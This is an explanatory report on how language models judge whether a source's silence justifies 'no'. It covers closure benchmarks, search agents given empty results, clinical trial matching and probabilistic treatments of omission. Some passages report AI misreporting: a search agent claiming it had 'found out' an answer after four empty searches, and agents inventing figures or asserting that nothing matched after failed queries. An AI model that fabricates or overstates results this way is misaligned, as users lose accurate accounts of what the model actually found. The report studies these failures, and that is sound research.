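| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9 | 99.3 | 99.7 | 100 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.6 | 78.5 | 57.0 | 100 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.6 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 100 |
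| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.3 | 68.8 | 49.7 | 100 |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 80.4 | 27.6 | 31.6 | 31.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.2 | 18.2 | 4.5 | 52.4 |

Llama 4 Scout's overall score is barely above what a program would get by ignoring the closure rule. Mistral Medium and the two DeepSeek models had a narrower problem, under-closure. Under the local rule, they often answered "unknown" when the prompt had declared the predicate complete, though they never answered "false" when it was open. Mistral Medium's overall score of 95.6% gives little sign of this, but the published percentages imply that about 41 of its roughly 42 errors per run were on local-rule prompts that declared the predicate complete.

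Llama 4 Maverick's near-perfect score suggests that the prompts are clear and the reference answers correct, so confusing questions probably didn't cause the other models' errors. Maverick dates from 2025 and beat four newer models, while Scout, from the same family and year, came last, so a model's age is a poor guide to this skill. Belardinelli and colleagues didn't test the strongest models of late 2026, which may well make fewer of these errors.

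Some of the scores also depend on how randomly the model generates its answers. The results above come from the least random setting. With more randomness, DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on the stricter measure fell from 77.4% to 61.1%, although its overall accuracy fell by only about three points.

The scenarios come from templates, so their language varies much less than that of real records. A high score shows that a model can follow a stated closure rule, which is easier than inferring the rule from a chart's wording or origin.

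### Acting, choosing between sources and updating

Belardinelli and colleagues also built three extensions to see how these errors affect decisions. In the first, *Ask/Act*, the model should approve a request if the statement is true, deny it if false, and ask for more information if unknown. When the closure rule made the statement false, every model except Maverick asked for more information at least 21% of the time. For Service F, that means asking about an approval when the record already shows that there isn't one.

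*SourceScope* gives the model source A, which is complete for a list of predicates, and source B, which is partial. The model has to judge a statement, choose the source that settles it, and classify the missing fact as open or closed. Mistral Medium judged the statement correctly 91.6% of the time but got all three parts right only 79.3% of the time, so some of its correct judgments came with the wrong source or the wrong classification. If the sources were hospital records, a doctor who saw only the answer wouldn't notice that the model had relied on the wrong one.

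*ClosureShift* consists of 100 conversations in which the facts stay the same but the list of complete predicates changes. At first no predicate is complete, so the answer is "unknown". Then all are complete, and the answer becomes "false". Finally, a shorter list replaces the full one. In half of the conversations, the shorter list still includes the queried predicate, so the answer should stay "false". In the other half, it should return to "unknown".

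The table shows how often each model made four kinds of error, as a percentage of the cases where that error was possible:

| Model | Asked instead of denying | Treated a complete source as open | Treated a partial source as complete | Dropped a "false" that still held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 23.4 | 28.6 | 0 | 33.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.8 | 14.5 | 0 | 4.0 |
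| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 21.1 | 4.7 | 29.7 | 18.0 |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 39.0 | 77.0 | 8.5 | 78.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 45.6 | 71.1 | 2.7 | 97.3 |

Most of these errors are forms of under-closure, but treating a partial source as complete is over-closure. DeepSeek V4 Flash did this 29.7% of the time, though it never made the equivalent mistake under the local rule in the main test, where there was only one source. A model that avoids over-closure with one source may therefore still commit it when comparing two.

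If a nurse tells a model that patient 12's whole chart is complete, then corrects this to say that only the allergy list is, the model should reopen questions about the patient's operations and relatives but still answer "no" when asked about a penicillin allergy. In ClosureShift, every model almost always changed its answer when it should have, but keeping an answer that still held was harder. Llama 4 Scout went back to "unknown" in 97.3% of the conversations where "false" was still correct, apparently because fewer parts were listed as complete, regardless of which ones remained.

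## Judging from a text whether its silence means no

Belardinelli and colleagues wrote the closure rule into every ClosureBench prompt, but real documents rarely come with one. A doctor who pastes in a chart doesn't usually say which of its lists are complete. The model has to judge that from the headings, the kind of document and any hint of how it was compiled.

### When a source covers the question

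*When Absence Is Evidence*, by Min, Edemacu and colleagues, gives a condition for making this judgment. Call the question q and the evidence E. S(q) is the scope that the question asks about, and S(E) is the scope that the evidence describes. If nothing in E supports the fact, its silence justifies "no" only when both of these hold:

```
1. E is complete for S(E).
2. S(q) ⊆ S(E)
```

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the question's scope also falls within the evidence's scope. If either line does not hold, or the text leaves it unclear, silence supports only the answer "unknown".

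The paper's example is a fictional conference, MLConf 2024. Somebody asks whether any paper, in any track, had a title containing "calibrated retrieval". The model sees a list of titles, none of which contains the phrase. The titles stay the same, but the description of the list changes:

| Description of the list | Complete for its own scope? | Scope includes every track? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
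| Top 20 results of a keyword search | No | Yes | Unknown |
| Official title index for the whole conference | Yes | Yes | No |
| Official title index for the main track | Yes | No | Unknown |

The main-track index cannot settle the question, because a workshop paper might have the phrase in its title. If the question were only about the main track, either index would justify "no". A "yes" is easier to justify because one matching title is enough, even if the list is incomplete.

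A model that looked only for words like "official" or "complete" would get the main-track index wrong. A complete list of antibiotic allergies could mislead it in the same way if the doctor asked about all drugs.

Completeness statements in databases follow the same logic but state the scope in a formal language, whereas here the model has to work out both scopes from prose.

### Same facts, different sources

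Min and colleagues built a benchmark, CROWN-QA, around this condition. Its main part has 2,500 pairs of invented texts about student records, grants, drug contraindications, legal rules and conference proceedings. The texts in each pair share a question and a set of facts and differ only in how they describe the source, so that one justifies "no" and the other leaves the answer unknown. The text that leaves the answer unknown is partial in half of the pairs and complete for the wrong scope in the other half.

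Some texts state outright that a list is complete or partial, and some say so in other words. Others only imply it through the kind of source. For example, three paper titles might come from a conference's "master index", which suggests a complete list, or its "highlights digest", which suggests a partial one. Still others mention a complete source but don't establish that the facts shown include everything in it.

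The researchers tested two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic. In their simplest prompt, they didn't explain the condition, but they did ask whether the absence "licenses a negative answer", which is more of a hint than most users would give. Even so, over-closure was common. Qwen answered "no" to 37% of the texts that left the answer unknown, Haiku to 41% and Gemma to 76%. Under-closure rates were 22% for Qwen, 12% for Haiku and 1% for Gemma. Qwen got both texts right in 43% of pairs, Haiku in 48% and Gemma in 23%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

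The models had the most trouble when a source only implied that it was incomplete. Under the four main prompts, they correctly answered "no" for 82% to 100% of the sources that implied completeness, such as a master index. For sources that implied incompleteness, such as a highlights digest, they correctly answered "unknown" only 0% to 28% of the time, and mostly treated the source as complete.

Some of the reference answers are debatable. An "update bulletin" might list everything, and Min and colleagues assigned the answers by design rather than asking people how they would read each text. But a highlights digest is hard to mistake for a complete list, and no model answered "unknown" for more than 32% of these digests under the same prompts.

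When the prompt explained the condition and told the models to reason step by step, they got both texts right in 95% to 100% of the pairs that stated whether the source was complete or partial, but in 6% to 15% of the pairs that only implied it. The models could apply the condition, but they didn't recognise from the kind of source that something might be missing.

These are small models, and the results don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

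### How prompts shift the errors

Min and colleagues tried seven prompts. The table gives over-closure and then under-closure, as percentages:

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition not explained | 37 / 22 | 41 / 12 | 76 / 1 |
| Condition explained | 27 / 13 | 13 / 20 | 45 / 5 |
| Explained, with step-by-step reasoning | 28 / 4 | 12 / 8 | 25 / 5 |
| Explained, with "unknown" as the default | 13 / 31 | 12 / 22 | 31 / 7 |
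| Explained, with a second look at the answer | 9 / 42 | 17 / 13 | 52 / 2 |
| Scopes written out first | 20 / 14 | 13 / 11 | 56 / 2 |
| Scopes written out first, with reasoning | 25 / 4 | 18 / 7 | 40 / 2 |

Explaining the condition made every model more accurate overall, but it also made Haiku and Gemma more likely to answer "unknown" when the source justified "no". Making "unknown" the default halved Qwen's unjustified "no" answers but more than doubled its unjustified "unknown" answers. Asking for a second look made Qwen far more cautious and Gemma less cautious.

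When sources only implied their coverage, a second look made Qwen more cautious about both complete and incomplete ones, but not much better at telling them apart. It answered "unknown" for 58% of the incomplete sources and 46% of the complete ones.

Step-by-step reasoning gave Haiku and Gemma their best overall results. But it cut Qwen's accuracy by 30 percentage points and Haiku's by 37 on the partial texts that mentioned a complete source, when they had to write out the scopes. Gemma's accuracy rose by 20 points on the same texts. A developer who looked only at average accuracy could miss these changes.

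The prompt that asked for the scopes also gives some idea of where the mistakes arise. The model had to describe what the question covers, then what the evidence covers and whether it is complete, and then decide whether the evidence covers the question. For each wrong answer, a program found the earliest of these that was wrong:

| Model | Scope of the question | Coverage of the evidence | Final decision |
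|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24% | 50% | 26% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24% | 45% | 31% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 27% | 72% | 1% |

The models most often went wrong in describing the evidence, which fits their difficulty with digests and bulletins. These are errors in what the models wrote, and their internal reasoning may have differed. In practice, a doctor could check the written scope, since "Covers all drug allergies, complete" is easier to challenge than a bare "no".

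### Real proceedings and drug labels

CROWN-QA also has 533 sets of texts from real conference proceedings and American drug labels. Each set has a question about whether a phrase appears, and three texts that don't contain it. For proceedings, the first text is the full title indexes of two collections, the second is the index of only one, and the third is a selection of titles from both.

For drug labels, the texts are the whole warnings section, one subsection, and the summary printed as "Highlights". One question is whether the warnings section of the atropine label contains the phrase "Impaired Renal Function". The whole section justifies answering "no", but the subsection on raised blood pressure doesn't.

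The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the prompt explained the condition and asked for step-by-step reasoning:

| Source and text | Correct answer | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceedings, both full indexes | No | 89 | 100 | 100 |
| Proceedings, one full index | Unknown | 100 | 98 | 94 |
| Proceedings, selected titles | Unknown | 67 | 28 | 3 |
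| Drug label, whole section | No | 95 | 100 | 98 |
| Drug label, one subsection | Unknown | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Drug label, Highlights | Unknown | 97 | 85 | 100 |

The models did well on drug labels, where headings mark the limits of each text and the Highlights state that they leave things out. The selected titles had no such warning, and Gemma treated nearly all of them as complete.

Given the same explanation of the condition but no instruction to reason, neither model distinguished complete sources from partial ones on the proceedings. Qwen answered "unknown" every time, even for the full indexes, while Gemma answered "no" almost every time.

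A correct "no" in this test means only that a particular phrase is missing from the warnings. A label that doesn't use the phrase "Impaired Renal Function" may describe the risk in other words, so the drug isn't necessarily safe for people with kidney disease.

### Retrieved passages and missing text

Many systems answer questions from passages retrieved by a search tool. *Sufficient Context* (2024) evaluates such systems by asking whether the passages are sufficient to infer the answer. In principle, an omission can meet this test, since a complete conference index is sufficient to infer "no" about anything it doesn't list. But whoever judges sufficiency must recognise that the index is complete, and one of the paper's prompts for making this judgement includes no guidance on that.

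The paper sorts responses into correct answers, abstentions and hallucinations. If a model answered "unknown" from a complete index, this scheme would count the answer as an abstention, so it would not distinguish under-closure from justified caution.

Fact-checking prompts can include a fixed rule for silence. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia text written by a language model, instructs its checker to treat evidence that doesn't mention a claim as "insufficient", never as refuting it. According to the paper, a naive checker without this rule confuses silence with contradiction and overcounts false claims. The rule suits ordinary web pages, which rarely list everything. It would cause under-closure with a complete crew list for Apollo 11, because the checker would label a claim that somebody else was aboard "insufficient" rather than false.

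Before judging what an omission means, a model has to notice it. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tests this by giving a model a document and a copy with parts removed, and asking what is missing. Across 14 models, marking the places where text was missing improved performance by 35.7% on average. Gaps in real records have no such marks, and there is usually no full version to compare them with. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. CROWN-QA tells the model that the fact is absent, so its scores measure only how well the model judges what the absence means.

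### When a search finds nothing

Search tools can hide the fact that information is missing, because they typically return their best few matches even if none is relevant. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, studied this with an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. They removed every passage that could answer any of 557 questions. They then compared giving the model the tool's ordinary results with giving it a message that the tool had found no reliable results and that the index might lack the information.

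The table shows how often each search agent abstained, averaged over two sets of questions. In the last column, the tool returned its ordinary results, but the system prompt included an instruction to answer "unknown" if those results didn't support an answer.

| Agent | Ordinary results | "No reliable results" message | Instruction in the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 94% | 19% |
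| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 100% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 57% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 3% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 4% | 21% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | 1% | Not tested |

The message worked well for the Qwen models. For Haiku, it worked better when it also suggested answering "unknown", which raised Haiku's abstention to 81%. A warning that the passages might be irrelevant hardly helped, because the agents still had text to draw on. Of the wrong answers agents gave from ordinary results, 65% copied words from an irrelevant passage.

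After four messages reporting no results, Search-R1, a small model trained to search, wrote that it had "found out" the answer.

Sonnet and Opus mostly answered from memory. This isn't over-closure, since a gap in the index doesn't give a model reason to doubt a fact it knows. But after the message, the models were right on about 39% of the questions and wrong on about 43%, although the automatic scoring may overstate the errors. A user who wanted answers backed by the index would not have known which ones to trust.

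In this experiment the tool had perfect information about when the answer was missing, but a real tool has to infer this. With Qwen3-8B, a simple detector recognised only 16% of the missing answers in one set of questions and 37% in the other. A stricter detector, which used a language model as a judge, recognised 61% and 71%, but it also refused about 30% of the questions that the index could answer.

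Failing to find support can also make a model abandon a correct answer. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) removed supporting documents from agents' search results, and every model then scored lower than it had without searching. The lack of support may have caused the drop, but the remaining documents may also have misled the agents.

### When "no results" means the query failed

An empty result from a database may mean only that the query used a term the database doesn't recognize, even though it looks more conclusive than a text's silence. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial service for finding people by job. A search for the seniority level "vp" at companies of a certain size returned 28,417 people. "Vice_president" means the same thing, as paracetamol and acetaminophen do, but the same search with that term returned no people and no error.

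Li and colleagues gave 12 models ordinary tasks using services of this kind. In 94 runs, the model ended with an empty result:

- In 41% of them, it told the user that nothing matched, and in 28% it did so without any hedging.
- In 12%, it invented a figure.
- In 11 of the 94 runs, the model tried another search term first, but none of these attempts found the records.

The models kept trying sensible synonyms, which could work only if one happened to match the service's own term. For one field, the documentation gave a single example of an accepted value, and the models chose a wrong value in all 88 attempts. When the researchers listed the accepted values in the tool's formal description, the models made no such errors in 89 attempts. The researchers are affiliated with the company whose platform carried the queries, but the fix is simple enough for others to test.

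A result can also be too short to support a conclusion. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) considers lookups that return only the first matching record. If a nurse asks an agent to update "the" record for Maria Lopez, one returned record doesn't show that there is only one patient of that name. A count or a full list would show whether there are others. In an audit of scientific tools, *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) found that failures often involved limits on how much information an agent received or what that information covered.

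Developers can make tools report these differences. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes separate labels for a lookup that succeeded and found nothing, one that failed, and one that returned outdated information. Only a successful lookup that found nothing could justify "no", and only if the source covers the question.

*Knowing When to Yield* (2026) applies a similar rule to an agent in ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text. The agent concludes that an object isn't in a place only after it has inspected that place and received a complete list of contents that doesn't include the object. It can't conclude anything about the cupboard from finding the drawer empty. Golden and colleagues' UNIX agent reasoned about directories in the same way.

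### Matching patients to clinical trials

A clinical trial has inclusion criteria, which a patient must meet, and exclusion criteria, which rule a patient out. Patient notes don't address all of them, so any program that matches patients to trials has to interpret silence.

*Zero-Shot Trial Matching with LLMs* (Wornow, Lozano and colleagues, 2024) illustrates its system with a criterion about a heart attack in the past six months. The sample output marks the criterion as not met, with medium confidence, because the note doesn't mention a heart attack.

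Whether that inference is sound depends on what the model has been given. The question covers the six months up to today. A full medical history taken this morning would cover that period, but a note from four months ago would miss the last four months. In the system illustrated, the model also receives only retrieved parts of the record, which weakens the inference further.

The harm from a wrong "no" depends on whether the criterion excludes patients or admits them. If a recent heart attack rules patients out, a wrong "no" could put someone at risk by letting them into the trial. If the trial is for people recovering from heart attacks, the same mistake would keep out a patient who qualifies.

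*Matching Patients to Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes TrialGPT, a system that can leave a criterion undecided. It labels each exclusion criterion "excluded", "not excluded", "not enough information" or "not applicable". Using OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023), it chose the right label for 87.3% of 1,015 pairs of patients and criteria, compared with 88.7% to 90.0% for doctors.

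TrialGPT correctly identified every criterion that excluded a patient, but it often confused the other three labels. The researchers also examined 26 predictions that the doctors had judged incorrect. In about 31% of them, TrialGPT had answered "not enough information" when the answer could be inferred from the note. Such an error isn't always under-closure, since some inferences rest on what a note contains rather than on what it omits.

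The notes in that test averaged only 89 words, so many of their omissions must have been uninformative. A short summary would probably mention a recent heart attack but could easily leave out whether the patient uses contraception.

TrialGPT then ranks the trials with a formula that treats silence differently for inclusion and exclusion criteria. The formula adds the share of inclusion criteria that the patient meets to two scores from the language model. It subtracts one point if the patient fails any inclusion criterion and another if any exclusion criterion applies.

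Suppose a patient meets nine of ten inclusion criteria and the note doesn't mention the tenth. If TrialGPT labels the tenth "not enough information", the criteria contribute 0.9 to the trial's score. If it labels it "not included", they contribute 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, which could push a suitable trial far down the list. For an exclusion criterion, this part of the formula treats "not excluded" and "not enough information" the same, so failing to mention a heart attack has the same effect as ruling one out.

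That is reasonable for a shortlist. In the researchers' pilot study, doctors sorted patients into "no" and "maybe", and a "maybe" led to further investigation. The same approach would be unsafe for a final decision to enrol someone, so the system should give staff a list of the criteria it left open, and they should check those with the patient.

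## How probable silence makes a negative answer

Most charts fall somewhere between a nurse's complete list and two items copied from an old letter. They include most of a patient's allergies but may miss one. In these cases it helps to ask how likely a penicillin allergy is, given that the chart doesn't mention one. The answer depends on two probabilities:

- *p* is the probability that the patient has the allergy, before anyone looks at the chart.
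- *r* is the probability that the chart would state or imply the allergy if the patient had it.

### Working out the probability

Suppose p is 0.1, so that 100 of 1,000 patients are allergic. The 0.1 is a round number for illustration, well above the true rate in the general population. Assume for now that charts never list an allergy the patient doesn't have.

If r is 0.9, the charts mention 90 of the 100 allergies and miss ten. The charts of the 900 other patients don't mention penicillin either. That makes 910 silent charts, of which ten belong to allergic patients, or 1.1%. In general, a fraction p(1 − r) of patients are allergic with a silent chart, and a fraction 1 − p are not allergic, so:

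```
P(allergic, given silence) = p(1 − r) / ( p(1 − r) + 1 − p )
```

| r | Allergic patients with silent charts | All silent charts | Probability of allergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 950 | 0.053 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 910 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 0 | 900 | 0 |

The closed-world assumption is the case r = 1. Silence then rules out the allergy however likely it was beforehand (unless it was certain, in which case the chart couldn't have been silent). When r = 0, silence leaves the probability at p. The open-world assumption leaves r unspecified rather than setting it to 0, so any row of the table could apply.

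A low p can make "no" probable even when silence is almost no evidence. A patient in London almost certainly doesn't speak Faroese, because so few people do. Charts rarely list languages, so the chart's silence adds almost nothing to that probability. Answering "no" may be a sensible bet, but it isn't a licensed negative.

The effect of silence is easier to see in odds. A probability of 0.1 means odds of 1 to 9, and silence multiplies the odds by 1 − r. With r = 0.9, they become 1 to 90. Two silent sources, each with r = 0.5, multiply the original odds by a quarter, giving 1 to 36, or a probability of about 2.7%, but only if their omissions are independent. If a clerk copied one chart from the other, the copy's silence adds no evidence.

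### Other reasons for silence

The formula assumes that a chart is always silent about an allergy the patient doesn't have. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, use a more general version. Write *s* for the probability of silence when the patient is not allergic:

```
P(allergic, given silence) = p(1 − r) / ( p(1 − r) + (1 − p)s )
```

Charts sometimes list false allergies. If they did so for 9% of the patients who aren't allergic, s would be 0.91, and the result for p = 0.1 and r = 0.9 would rise only from 1.1% to 1.2%.

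Recorded denials matter much more. In the Pakistani hospital that Obeidat and colleagues studied, the clinical notes gave an allergy status for 25% of patients. Suppose the notes were as likely to record a denial for a patient without an allergy as an allergy for a patient with one. Then r is 0.25, and the simple formula gives 7.7%. But s is 0.75, the same as 1 − r, so silence is equally likely with or without an allergy, and the right figure is still 10%. If staff normally write "no known allergies" when they have checked, a blank suggests that they haven't checked.

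Silence can even count in favour of a claim. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (Young, Madsen and Yousefi, 2023) gives the example of someone who accuses a partner of having an affair, and the partner says nothing. An innocent partner would probably have denied it, so the silence suggests guilt.

The researchers tested this kind of reasoning with 325 people, who read about politicians ignoring a question on the effects of tax reforms. When the question was whether the reforms had made the nation richer, which the government would have liked to confirm, readers took silence as a sign that the reforms hadn't. The effect was stronger when the politician was the finance minister and when the question came up in parliament, where lying was illegal.

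### "If it were true, I would know"

People usually reason from silence without numbers. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If the statement were true, I would know it.
2. I do not know it.
3. Therefore, it is false.

Moore (1985), in *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*, gives his reason for believing that he has no older brother. Nobody ever told him so, and he didn't work it out from other evidence. He simply believes that he would know about an older brother if he had one, and he doesn't know of any. Moore wrote a logic for such reasoning, in which L means "I believe that":

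```
brother → L brother
¬L brother
so ¬brother
```

The conclusion follows strictly from the premises. Moore contrasts this with guessing that he is probably an eldest son because he is an MIT graduate and most MIT graduates are eldest sons. Someone who made that guess could discover an older brother and still believe that most MIT graduates are eldest sons. In the argument about knowledge, the same discovery would show that one of the premises was false. Moore therefore says the argument is not "defeasible", even though learning something new can make someone withdraw its conclusion.

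Either premise of this argument can be false. If a man's parents gave up a son for adoption before the man was born, he may never have heard of this brother, in which case the first premise is false for him. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* calls this premise the epistemic closure principle and argues that some good arguments from ignorance don't need it. A low p can sometimes take its place, as with the patient who probably doesn't speak Faroese.

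The second premise seems harder to get wrong than the first, but people do get it wrong when they overlook things they know. *Reasoning from Incomplete Knowledge* (Collins, Warnock and colleagues, 1975) describes a person who was asked whether Springfield is in Kentucky, first inferred that it wasn't, and then changed the answer after remembering more. Moore's logic rules out this kind of error because the reasoner has unlimited time and memory, and L is true of exactly the things he believes. To judge the second premise, a language model has to estimate its own recall, which is harder still.

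Weakening the first premise to "I would probably know" makes the argument invalid. Suppose a hospital carries out a routine check on 95% of its patients (p = 0.95) and records 90% of the checks (r = 0.9). Out of 1,000 patients, 95 had an unrecorded check and 50 had none. If a patient's notes don't mention the check, there is therefore a 66% chance that it happened. The notes would probably have mentioned a check, but a high r isn't enough to conclude that the check probably didn't happen when p is also high.

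### How people judge what they would know

Collins and colleagues wanted SCHOLAR, a computer program that taught geography, to reason from gaps in its knowledge as people do. Its rule was roughly that a thing probably lacks a property if the program has recorded that property for several things of the same kind, and has at least as much information about this one but no record of the property. For example, if SCHOLAR had less important cities recorded as ports but not São Paulo, it could infer that São Paulo wasn't a port. The less important cities give a rough estimate of r because they show how much detail the program's memory contains.

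People can go wrong when they reason this way. When asked whether South America had oil outside Venezuela, one respondent answered "Not particularly" and added that only Venezuela made money from it. Collins and colleagues think he assumed that he would have known of other producers if there were any. Other South American countries were making money from oil, though less than Venezuela.

Gentner and Collins (1981), in *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*, tested what makes such inferences seem stronger. They gave 14 students short stories and asked how likely it was that someone had had a particular experience, from −5 for certainly not to +5 for certainly. In one story, a niece had seen an oriole and a starling, and the question was whether she had also seen a robin, or a less memorable bird, a wren. Half of the stories added that the person didn't remember the experience:

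| Experience | Nothing said about memory | Person doesn't remember it |
|---|---|---|
| Memorable, such as seeing a robin | 2.39 | −0.97 |
| Less memorable, such as seeing a wren | 0.12 | −0.59 |

Forgetting lowered the rating by 3.36 points for memorable experiences and 0.71 for others. It also had a larger effect when the person knew the subject well, with an average of −1.46 for experts and −0.10 for novices. The students were in effect using a higher r for memorable events and for experts. The study was small and measured what people find convincing rather than how often they are right, but the pattern is sensible. Similarly, a missing chart entry is better evidence against a past anaphylactic shock than against a mild rash, because staff are more likely to record the shock.

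Logic textbooks have long listed the argument from ignorance as a fallacy, with examples such as "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't". Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argue that these examples are weak rather than unsound. The ghost argument is weak because ghosts are improbable to begin with and we have no good test for them. The same form of argument can be strong when a good test exists.

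Hahn and colleagues illustrate this with a staff picnic. The organiser says that a colleague called Smith "hasn't said that he's not coming". If nobody has replied to the invitation yet, the remark is no reason to expect Smith. If everybody has replied, Smith is coming. Between these extremes, confidence that he is coming should rise with the number of replies. They connect this with Reiter's closed-world assumption and argue that closure is a matter of degree.

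The picnic example also shows that silence can support a "yes" when the source would normally report a "no". In one of their experiments, students rated how convincing such arguments were. For a library catalogue, they rated "it doesn't say the book is off the shelf, so the book is there" 6.2 on average, and "it doesn't say the book is on the shelf, so the book isn't there" 4.0. The students presumably expected a catalogue to report missing books more reliably than present ones.

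### "I would have heard about it by now"

Other people's knowledge can support the first premise too. If the Eiffel Tower had collapsed, you would have heard, so it probably hasn't. In *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, a 2022 newspaper column, the philosopher Sanford Goldberg calls this the "no news shortcut". It is risky when someone's news sources don't cover the subject. Goldberg told a friend that extreme poverty had fallen greatly over two decades, and the friend denied it because he thought he would have heard. The fall was real but had received little coverage.

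According to Goldberg, the shortcut assumes that the facts are easy to observe, that competent reporters would publish them, and that the reports would reach you. All three steps must succeed, so r is the product of their probabilities. Likewise, if a patient notices 90% of reactions, reports 90% of those to staff, and staff record 90% of what they are told, r for the patient's chart is only 0.73. With p = 0.1, the chance of an allergy when the chart lists none is then 2.9%, more than twice what it would be with r = 0.9.

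The importance of a claim affects every step of this reasoning. In *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2026) argues that laypeople can use it to dismiss objections to the main findings of climate science, because a real change in expert opinion would make the news. But they can't use it to dismiss a video that puts the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 2.45 to 3.98 degrees instead of 2.5 to 4, or a new date for the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini, because few news outlets would report either.

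### Do probabilities make the distinction unnecessary?

If closure is a matter of degree, the choice between open and closed worlds can look like a crude substitute for estimating r. On this view, a model should estimate the probability of an allergy and then weigh how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that giving penicillin to an allergic patient is 50 times as bad as settling for a second-choice antibiotic. Penicillin is then the better choice if the probability of allergy is below 2%. A silent chart with r = 0.9 justifies giving it and one with r = 0.5 doesn't, although neither list is complete. Answering "unknown" in both cases is little help to a doctor who must treat an unconscious patient now. If wrong answers are penalized, the same kind of comparison can also settle whether a model should answer at all.

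This argument is strong, but it relies on good probabilities. The usual standard is *calibration*, which means that 5% of the statements a model rates 5% likely should be true. That standard is too weak here. Imagine 1,000 complete allergy lists, whose patients have no unlisted allergies, and 1,000 copied lists that never mention penicillin, where 10% of the patients are allergic to it. A model that assigned a 5% chance of an unlisted penicillin allergy to all 2,000 patients would be perfectly calibrated, but it would not distinguish the complete lists from the copied ones, which is what the doctor needs to know.

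Someone therefore has to find out r for each source. A nurse's declaration that the list is complete is evidence that r is close to 1. People who prefer probabilities still need such declarations, but they can allow for nurses' mistakes.

Current models may not use this evidence well. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that a language model's confidence did not properly reflect how unreliable the evidence it was given was, and that incomplete evidence slightly raised its confidence.

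Defenders of the distinction also object that a single probability doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. Suppose an audit has found that a hospital's charts mention exactly half of all penicillin allergies. With p = 0.1, a chart that mentions no allergy still leaves a 5.3% probability of one. At another hospital, nobody knows how complete the charts are, so a statistician treats every value of r from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The average is 0.5, so the result is again 5.3%. For a doctor who has to decide immediately, the two cases are the same. But if the doctor can ask how the charts were compiled, the answer could move the second hospital's figure anywhere between 0 and 10%, while the first hospital's would hardly change. A 50% estimate based on thousands of similar patients differs in the same way from one based on no evidence.

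Probability theory can represent this difference by keeping the whole range of values for r instead of just the average. The objection therefore holds against a model that outputs a single number, but not against the probabilistic approach as a whole.

A separate problem is that rules and audits need definite categories. Nobody can apply a rule such as "give penicillin if there is a recorded denial" to a probability of 1.1% without setting a cut-off. An auditor given only the 1.1% has nothing to check. *When Absence Is Evidence* calls a justified "no" a "certified negative", and an auditor can check that label by asking who declared the list complete and what it covered.

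A cut-off turns probabilities into categories, but those categories can't be combined safely. Suppose 100 unrelated patients have charts that don't mention an allergy, and each still has a 1.1% chance of having one. A system with a 2% cut-off would answer "no" for every patient. If it then concluded that none of the 100 was allergic, it would probably be wrong, because the chance that at least one is allergic is about 67%. Certain denials can be combined without this problem, but real lists are never quite certain, and a system that treats them as certain will accumulate the same errors without showing them. It makes sense to use categories for the rule and the audit, and to keep the probabilities for any conclusion that draws on many records.

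### Ranges instead of single numbers

*Imprecise probability* represents ignorance with a set of plausible probability distributions, which *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) calls a credal set. Each statement then has a lower and an upper probability. Suppose the prior probability of an allergy is p = 0.1, and r is the probability that an allergy would be listed. If nothing is known about r, the probability of an allergy when none is listed ranges from 0 to 0.1. If r is between 0.5 and 0.9, the range narrows to between 0.011 and 0.053. If the list is complete, r is 1 and the probability is 0.

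Database researchers have used the same idea. An ordinary probabilistic database gives each listed fact a probability and, under the closed-world assumption, gives every missing fact probability 0. *On Constrained Open-World Probabilistic Databases* (Friedman and Van den Broeck, 2019) builds on a 2016 proposal by Ceylan and colleagues that lets a missing fact have any probability from 0 up to a chosen limit.

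Open-world probability ranges can be too wide to be useful. Friedman and Van den Broeck describe a database of 500 people that lists some as scientists and some as living in Springfield, but nobody as both. Under closed-world reasoning, the probability that any scientist lives in Springfield is 0. Open-world reasoning gives a range from 0 to almost exactly 1, because a small chance for each of 500 people adds up to near certainty that at least one is a scientist living there. When the researchers use general statistics to limit scientists to 5% of people and Springfield residents to 0.5%, the upper end falls to 0.96, which is more reasonable but still leaves the question open.

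*Probabilistic Databases with an Infinite Open-World Assumption* (2018) gives each missing fact a single small probability instead of a range. In one example, the values halve repeatedly, so their sum is finite even over infinitely many facts. This makes the mathematics work, but the values were chosen without evidence about the facts.

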